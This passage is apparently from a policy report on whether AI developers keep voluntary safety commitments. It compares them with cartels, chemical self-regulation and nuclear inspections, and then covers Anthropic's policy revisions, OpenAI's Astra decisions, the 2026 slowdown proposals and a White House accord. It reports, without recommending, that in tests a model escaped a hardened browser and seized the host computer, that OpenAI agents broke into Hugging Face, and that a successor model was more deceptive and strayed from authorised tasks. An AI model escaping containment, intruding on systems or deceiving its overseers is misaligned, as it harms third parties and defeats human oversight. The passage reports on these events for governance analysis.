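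Groups that had talked kept prices higher even after they could no longer talk. Fonseca and Normann let some groups of four chat, then switched the chat off. Prices in the silent rounds that followed averaged 67, though they drifted downwards over time. In groups that had not yet talked, prices averaged 6. There were only six markets of each kind, and the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

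Talking was less effective at repairing cooperation. In groups of four that could chat, once the price fell below 99, it had a 9% chance of returning to 100 in the next round.

The kind of information companies exchange also affects prices. Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, compared "hard" information, which is verifiable and concerns what companies have already done, with "soft" information about what they intend to do. Soft information raised prices substantially, while hard information raised them only slightly. Rivals seem to need a shared plan before records of past conduct help them much.

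These experiments show that informal messages can sustain cooperation without a signed text or any penalty beyond the other players' response. But Fonseca and Normann's students saw every price at the end of each round, so they knew about any betrayal within minutes. AI developers would be relying on what rivals chose to reveal about their internal work. The students could also lose a round without serious consequences.

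### A written safety code with no penalties

Following a safety code means spending money to prevent harm, so such a code is more like an AI safety threshold than a price agreement is. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, including companies that ran their plants well. In 1988, the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program that had begun in Canada. Members had to accept its principles and detailed written codes on subjects such as plant safety, pollution and the transport of chemicals. They assessed their own progress, and the program had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

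King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program worked. They used 1987–1996 data from a federal inventory in which American plants report their toxic chemical releases. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry.

The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their industries. After joining, they reduced their emissions more slowly than companies that stayed out. King and Lenox found no evidence that the program had sped up improvement, and concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

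Joining gave a company some of the program's good reputation whether or not it changed its behavior, so membership appealed to companies with a poor record. The worked game shows the same problem, since a company that plans to race is also glad to sign when signing requires little. The program's written codes were not vague, and members met regularly through their association, but outsiders had no way to check a member's performance and members faced no penalty for doing badly.

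The result for emissions may not hold for accidents, which prompted the program. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that plants belonging to Responsible Care members had fewer accidents than comparable plants. This may be because an explosion is expensive for the company that causes it, while neighbors bear much of the harm from routine pollution. If so, a code without penalties works best where companies already have a reason to follow it and mainly need to learn how.

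AI developers may therefore keep promises to protect their own systems from theft or sabotage more readily than promises to delay a profitable model. Their safety frameworks resemble the early version of Responsible Care in that each company largely judges its own compliance. The chemical association eventually added certification by independent auditors, but only after well over a decade. Emissions were also a lenient test of self-regulation, because a plant that polluted too much one year could improve the next.

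### Inspections, ratings and insurance in nuclear power

The American nuclear industry set up a much stronger system after its own disaster. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Rees (1994) explains in *Hostages of Each Other* that the companies were unusually willing to cooperate because their executives believed another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

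INPO wrote detailed standards for running a plant. Every couple of years, it sent a team that included experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant. The inspectors read the plant's procedures and watched people work. INPO then gave the plant a rating, which it kept from the public but revealed to the heads of the other companies at a closed annual meeting. An executive with a badly run plant had to face colleagues whose businesses that plant put at risk.

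A poor rating also cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer considered INPO ratings when setting premiums. The insurer required its members to belong to INPO. The companies shared losses through the insurer, which gave them another reason to care about one another's performance.

Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix the problems. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a harsh assessment of its management, and the two most senior executives left. INPO could press for higher standards than the law required, but only the government could close a plant. Rees concludes that INPO's influence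 depended on the regulator behind it.

The effects of the nuclear industry's written standards, inspections and consequences for poor results are hard to separate because they were introduced together. The standards gave inspectors something to measure, and the inspections gave executives reliable information about one another. Compared with the early Responsible Care, the most important additions were probably outside inspection and the consequences of a bad result. No study can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care, because every nuclear company joined. Safety indicators such as unplanned emergency shutdowns improved greatly during the 1980s, but the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

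INPO has also missed serious problems. Its teams had been visiting the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years when workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining.

In *Deep Water* (2011), the commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that oil companies create a safety body similar to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It recognized that oil companies would worry more than nuclear operators about revealing proprietary information to competitors. Most electricity companies in INPO's early years had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching one another how to run a reactor. AI developers face the same problem as oil companies, or a worse one, because an inspector borrowed from a rival could learn how to build a better model.

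AI developers may partly share the fear that held INPO together, since an accident caused by one developer's model could bring strict regulation on all of them. But a nuclear company gained little when a competitor's plant shut down, while an AI developer could win customers from a rival that paused.

The reactors INPO inspected also changed slowly. A reactor was much the same two years after it was rated, so the companies had time to act on what the inspectors found. A frontier developer can release several generations of models in two years, so its inspectors would need to be present almost continuously. They would also need the power to stop work before it crossed a threshold, which INPO never had.

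## Have the pledges and thresholds that AI developers published lasted?

The White House pledges and the first safety framework date only from 2023, so it is too early to measure how long such commitments last, as Levenstein and Suslow did for cartels. But three years is long enough to see whether companies have followed their commitments and whether they have changed them. Outsiders need to check both, because a company that relaxes a rule before doing what it prohibited will still pass a check for compliance.

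### What companies did about their pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments do not specify what counts as keeping them, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. For example, the promise to prioritize research on the risks AI poses to society became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

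A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Wang and colleagues did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the top six scores, all at least 60%. This may reflect the kind of company that joins, but two of the 30 indicators cover a forum for sharing information, so membership itself probably raised their scores.

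Companies did worst on protecting the weights of unreleased models. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public proof that a company kept this commitment, though the company may still have kept it. The companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments, and a company with good security may not want to describe it. Some signatories also build few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

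A high score cannot show that the pledge changed anything, since a company may have planned the same work before it signed. Partly to address this, Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories of future pledges publish a report within six months describing what they did for each item. The 17% security score is the study's most troubling result for a rival deciding whether to trust a promise, because a company with excellent hidden security looks the same from outside as one with none.

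Each company that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in France in February 2025. METR's 2025 study covered twelve published frameworks, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still relied on that count in July 2026. Twenty companies had signed, so METR's study included no framework from at least eight of them.

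The signatories had also promised to stop developing a model if its risk was too high. Only eight of METR's twelve frameworks set conditions for doing so, so at most eight of the twenty signatories had put that promise into a document of their own. A newer count would be harder to interpret, because California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, and a company may now publish one to comply.

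According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, made their own pledge in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Five others signed an updated version in July 2025, which added risks of misuse "in frontier fields". DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and for skill at cyberattacks, but it did not publish the tests, so nobody could use Wang and colleagues' method to score the company.

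Anthropic graded itself. In October 2024, a year after its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of the document:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks it had named for testing autonomy without first updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
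- Tests in one area could not show the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had put anyone at more than minimal risk, and a three-day delay is minor. In three of the four cases, it responded by changing or clarifying the rule. For instance, it extended the three-month interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse. That may well be true, but in a contract between two companies, the one that missed the deadline would have needed the other's consent to move it.

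### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, according to the changelog attached to the latest version. The table lists the changes that most affect how firm the policy is.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version, with a promise to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the promise; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; replaces tests named in advance with a general argument that a model is far from the thresholds |
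| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; drops a promise to define the tests for the next level by the time models reach the current one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the list of thieves whom weight security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the promise to pause with company plans and separate recommendations for the industry; drops the cyber category |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
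| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, request external reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; shares complete risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance |

Not all of these changes loosened the policy. Version 2.0 added a danger that the first version had not covered, and version 3.2 gave people outside management a new power. Anthropic generally defends the looser parts by arguing that detailed rules go out of date. It argued that its most accurate tests changed so often that it made little sense for the board to approve them in advance, and by 2026 it considered fixed lists of required safeguards too rigid for models that did not exist yet. This resembles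 the usual argument for relational contracts, which Baker, Gibbons and Murphy study and in which the parties adapt the terms as they learn.

An outsider might still be uneasy about the timing of version 2.2. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first switched on its stronger protections, it also excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers those protections had to stop. The company argued that the danger came from large numbers of users gaining access to an unguarded model, most likely by bypassing its filters, and that the few employees capable of stealing the weights hardly changed the risk. That argument is reasonable, but a company that had failed to meet its own standard could have made the same change, and a rival could not have told the two cases apart.

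### What happened to the promise to pause

As late as May 2025, Anthropic summarized its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. Neither that commitment nor the duty to pause that backed it depended on what other companies did.

Version 3.0 removed the duty to pause. Anthropic's reason was the collective problem described earlier, that the world may be less safe if a careful company stops while careless ones continue. The remaining duty to delay is in an appendix about competitors, where Anthropic distinguishes three situations.

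| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own risk reduction at least matches theirs |
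| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met when its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or when AI has helped to double the pace of AI progress. The promises about delay would not apply to a model merely because it could help a novice build a biological weapon.

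The table also omits the case in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Neither promise to delay applies then, because Anthropic has no clear lead and cannot show that every competitor is safe. The original policy still required Anthropic to stop in this situation, where a promise to stop would put a company at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the table, and version 3.1 makes clear that it may, but any company may pause with or without a policy.

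The main argument against this kind of loosening, made by Anterola and colleagues, is that when one company adopts weaker triggers, or triggers that outsiders cannot check, the others come under pressure to match it. Anthropic's example has more influence than most because its 2023 policy was the first of its kind, and GovAI counts such frameworks among the foundations of the laws in California, New York and the EU.

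Still, a company that expects to break a promise gives its rivals better information by withdrawing it publicly than by leaving the text in place and ignoring it later. Anthropic also added duties in exchange. It must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead partly because other companies' models are just as dangerous, it must say so and describe how its safeguards compare with theirs. Where that argument plays a major role, it must also get the approval of its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. These duties make it harder to loosen a standard quietly, but they do not force the company to stop.

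Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI research under the new wording. The company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was unsure. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns where the company's research is heading.

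A few days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised the threshold's definition on July 8 so that it is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found that hard to define. It declared the revised threshold met four months later, though the revision may have affected the date.

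Under the 2023 policy, the question in November would have been whether Anthropic's safeguards were ready. Under version 3.4, it also matters whether Anthropic has a clear lead over other companies or can show that all its close competitors have their risks under control. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

### A cyber threshold that never arrived

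In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated and destructive cyberattacks as a concern, but said that neither the exact threshold nor the required safeguards were clear yet. Anterola and colleagues found that version 3.0 dropped the cyber category without settling either, so the company went on testing its models' cyber skills with no written commitment to act on any given result. Version 3.4 still leaves out cyberattacks. The four dangers it lists are known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel types of these weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

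An "undecided" entry let readers know that a rule was on its way, and it gave employees and outsiders something to ask about. If a company never sets a threshold, nobody can accuse it of missing one. For rivals who might want to share a limit on cyber ability, the omission matters more than most of the rewording in the table of versions, because there is no text from Anthropic for them to match.

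### How one company's rules come to depend on another's

OpenAI wrote an exception into its safety commitments a year before Anthropic did. When it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI added that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update singled out this clause.

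Google DeepMind's version is milder. In a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote, the company says its framework will reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This describes how well the measures work and gives Google no explicit right to drop them, but it is the reason the company would give if it ever wanted to do so.

None of the three companies promised anything to the others, but each has in effect published how its caution depends on theirs, and each can read what the others published. An executive at any of them can work out that careful conduct will help keep the rivals careful, and that a reckless release will give them an excuse to be less careful. The written documents therefore amount to an informal understanding, although none of them states it.

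The arrangement is fragile. Suppose a fourth company, which need not have signed or published any commitment, releases a highly capable model with poor safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its requirements, subject to its four conditions. Anthropic's promise to match its close competitors lapses, because it can no longer show that all of them have their risks under control. If OpenAI does lower its requirements, Google has two examples of organizations that do not provide similar protection, OpenAI and the fourth company.

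A promise that requires good conduct from every rival gets weaker as the field grows, even if the typical rival is quite responsible. If each of Anthropic's close competitors independently had a 90% chance of being able to make a strong case for safety, Anthropic's condition would hold 90% of the time with one competitor, 59% with five, and 35% with ten. These numbers are invented, and real companies' chances are not independent, but the decline is hard to avoid.

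Arguments about marginal risk, the danger that one company's model adds to what already exists, have a similar weakness. If five companies each offer a model with no filter on questions about weapons, withdrawing any one of them barely inconveniences an attacker. Each company can truthfully report that its own model adds little danger, even though the five companies together created all of it.

Some terms in the documents discourage developers from weakening their safeguards to match competitors. OpenAI's fourth condition requires it to stay more protective than the careless developer, so it cannot lower its safeguards to the same level. Anthropic promises to try to adopt a competitor's better safeguards, so one unusually careful company could in principle raise the standard for others. This upward pressure is weaker than the downward pressure, though, because Anthropic promises only an effort,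 and only when the safeguard costs no more than it cost the competitor.

Both companies would also need to know how their rivals behave. OpenAI said in a November 2026 essay, described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company without that knowledge can hardly confirm "rigorously" that the landscape has changed. It might therefore not use the clause, or it might use it based on suspicion, the misreading that ended cooperation in the worked game.

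OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its main statements about releasing a dangerous model in 2026. Anthropic's case is more troubling for anyone who hopes that conditions like these will stay unused, because Anthropic rewrote its policy before any careless rival had forced it to. It judged that situation likely enough to prepare for.

### Promises that companies kept

Some published commitments have been kept. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, because it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached the AI research threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Under version 3.0, it also publishes a list of dated goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. One was to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters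 at least as well as all the outsiders who had earned rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026, nearly three months early. The company set the goal and judged the result itself, and meeting the goal did not require it to give up any sales.

OpenAI's decisions on its Astra models are stronger evidence, because they delayed a product. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes two levels of danger. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or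 carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction.

The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out what it would do about Critical capabilities. If a model reached that level, the company would have to write the standard while the model was on hold.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and monitoring of the model's reasoning. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these controls. Eleven days later, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework itself and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing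 overhead.

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model to reach that level. In tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser and taken over the computer running it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. OpenAI also argued that its safeguards were now good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for the previous model, and other filters backed up those refusals. In tests built to tempt a model into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, the previous model tried in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

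OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the public release on September 3, two days after the designation and less than four weeks after the first warning.

Whether OpenAI followed its written rule depends on what counts as a Critical standard. The company delayed, added safeguards during development, and published its reasons. But on a strict reading, the rule called for a halt to further development until a Critical standard existed, and in August OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. If those controls were the standard, the company complied, but OpenAI itself decided both that they were and that Astra met them.

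OpenAI had another concern besides the threshold. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI agents running a cyber test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks to harden its systems. It delayed some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted its large frontier run only on August 28. A company embarrassed by such an incident may slow down even without a framework. The framework probably added a public name for the danger, which made a quiet release harder.

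The next delay owed less to a written threshold. OpenAI shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model fell short in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives the company's safety standards as the reason for the decision. Those standards partly involve the company's framework. OpenAI said in September that Critical cyber models must meet a very high standard of alignment, because they could do harm without a malicious user, and the same requirement would presumably apply to a Critical model's successor. But the framework's levels measure capability, and GPT-6.1 failed because of its behavior, so the delay looks more like a discretionary decision than the result of crossing a threshold.

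OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models for a time in September, according to the Free Press Journal, and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It paused without knowing what its rivals were doing, which is a fair objection to any theory that companies hold back only if others do, at least for pauses of a few weeks. In the worked game, a company can hold back alone when losing a round does it little harm, and OpenAI had just broadly released its most capable model to date.

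Rivals could not easily have joined the Astra delay, because no other major developer had a threshold equivalent to the one at which OpenAI stopped. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's single cyber threshold corresponds roughly to OpenAI's High level, that Anthropic has no cyber threshold, and that neither company has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level.

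## How did the slowdown promises of 2026 become a signed text?

OpenAI acted alone when it delayed Astra, under a threshold that no rival shared. In the same months, people at the leading companies were proposing that the companies all slow down together. Between June and December 2026, these proposals went from a company essay to social media posts to a single page that six executives signed at the White House. The signed page contains duties, which have had dates since December. It doesn't limit how fast any company may develop AI, although such a limit was the point of the original proposals.

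### An offer with two conditions

The first offer came in June in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the company's research institute. The essay was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic had not reached that point, but by May its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems. Favaro and Clark thought slowing down would probably be good if it were possible, unless it simply let the least cautious developers catch up.

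Anthropic wrote that it "expected" to slow down or temporarily pause if developers had systems to confirm that others had really stopped, and if other developers at or near the frontier also slowed down or paused in a way those systems could confirm. This was at most a conditional commitment. Anthropic was predicting its own behavior, and it named no capability level, date or duration.

Favaro and Clark acknowledged how much was missing. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check the others. Someone would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. A written protocol would need all of these terms, and the essay supplied none of them. The protocol would also have to detect secret violations, since a training run is far easier to hide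 than a missile silo and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Governments took decades to build inspection systems for other technologies.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) dates the essay to June 4 and describes it as the first explicit call by a frontier laboratory for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* called the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control. Both descriptions are fair. But nobody could hold Anthropic to the offer until the checking systems existed, so a company with no intention of pausing could have made the same one. Anthropic unconditionally promised only to research such systems and to organize discussions with policymakers and other companies.

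### A request from the staff

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and governance that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They gave the collective action problem as their reason, and thought it applied to countries as well as companies.

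The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The list kept growing, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signers.

None of this bound the signers' employers. The signers asked a government to help build tools for slowing AI development, but nobody promised to use them. Nor did the signers agree on whether slowing down was wise. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

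The companies' replies differed more than the list of names suggests. Anthropic welcomed the statement. OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Google replied only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

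John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the best reason for signing such a vague text. He thought signing would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Researchers at each company may have been willing to slow down while assuming that their rivals were not. A public list of senior names from several companies makes that assumption harder to maintain. In the worked game, the list would raise each company's estimated chance that the other will hold, which helps cooperation start even though nobody has agreed to any terms.

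### Nine hours on September 12

Six weeks later, Amodei went further in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

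He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team of outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
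- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support, because competition law may stand in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Embedded evaluators could make a slowdown easier to check, but a company can admit them without slowing down. For the second step, Amodei proposed no particular rate, but he suggested that democracies could slow down by no more than their companies' lead over China.

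The third step was a range of possible agreements, which the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes. Amodei considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Shared testing before release would be harder, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still, and a full pause the hardest.

Support came quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times:

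| Eastern time | Who | Public response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Publishes the essay |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX, which owns xAI | "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agrees "that we need to pace the frontier" |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Calls the direction correct, with details still to work through |

Musk's support was the surprise, since he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. By evening, four rivals had publicly accepted that they should slow down, but their understanding was informal. Amodei's essay set out three steps, which none of the others had accepted as terms. They had each endorsed the essay in a sentence or two. Altman came closest to accepting the steps, calling embedded evaluators a great idea and saying OpenAI would adopt them too.

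Altman also explained that pacing meant progress would remain rapid, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be". This is almost impossible for rivals to check, because they can see when a company releases a model but not how much sooner it could have done so. Two companies could both believe they were going slowly while each thought the other was racing.

David Sacks, a former Trump official who remained influential on technology policy, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the talk of safety was an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favor or an election-season trick. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. On September 23, he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

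### A standards body without a government

The companies were also in contact outside the public exchange. On September 15, OpenAI disclosed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set AI standards (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). The idea came from Hassabis, who had called in July for an American organization, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

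FINRA works under a federal regulator, and the companies had wanted federal oversight too. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. By late September, the three companies intended to go ahead without the government and launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

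*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of that reporting, gives the most detail on what the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would do. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also spell out how laboratories should carry out the voluntary promises they had already made. This could be its most useful job, since so many of those promises leave the company to decide what counts as keeping them.

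The working group had not settled whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members thought the center lacked the resources for the growing task and wanted to supplement its work with more tests.

Membership was another open question. The planners did not expect to include Meta, or many developers of openly downloadable models, in the first round of evaluations. The standards could cover their models later if they became capable enough, and the authority would set that threshold. Some people in the industry feared that this would let the founders set an entry barrier for competitors. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

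A shared threshold that leaves out Meta would leave out one of the developers most likely to undercut it, though the founders could answer that a standard has to start somewhere and that three companies can agree sooner than ten. Stan found no account of the authority's enforcement powers, so even its members might be able to ignore it. In early December, the authority's target date had not yet arrived.

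### One page at the White House

The government had meanwhile produced its own text. The White House had told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before it stepped in further. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the White House's earlier plan for a joint public-private regulator, according to the same Chinese account.

On September 29, both men signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's new official term for AI. The other company signatories were Amodei, Musk, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text, in which each company agrees to set up four layers of control:

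1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as they should, both in training and in use. They cover "areas like" cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and they must keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
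4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external reviewers.

Large companies oversee their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, outside auditors and a board committee. Applied to safety, the arrangement makes particular people responsible and makes it harder for a board to claim later that it wasn't told about a problem.

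The accord does not specify how safe a model must be. It contains no capability threshold and no number, and it never requires a company to hold back a model or stop training. Auditors are to check that the controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a company with weak controls would pass if they worked as planned.

The accord is also not legally enforceable, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time, but this prospect put little pressure on them, because Trump promised the same day that the government would not limit AI development. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously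 promised to.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign. As a result, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are parties to both the accord and the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement.

### A call in Paris and a proposal for a law

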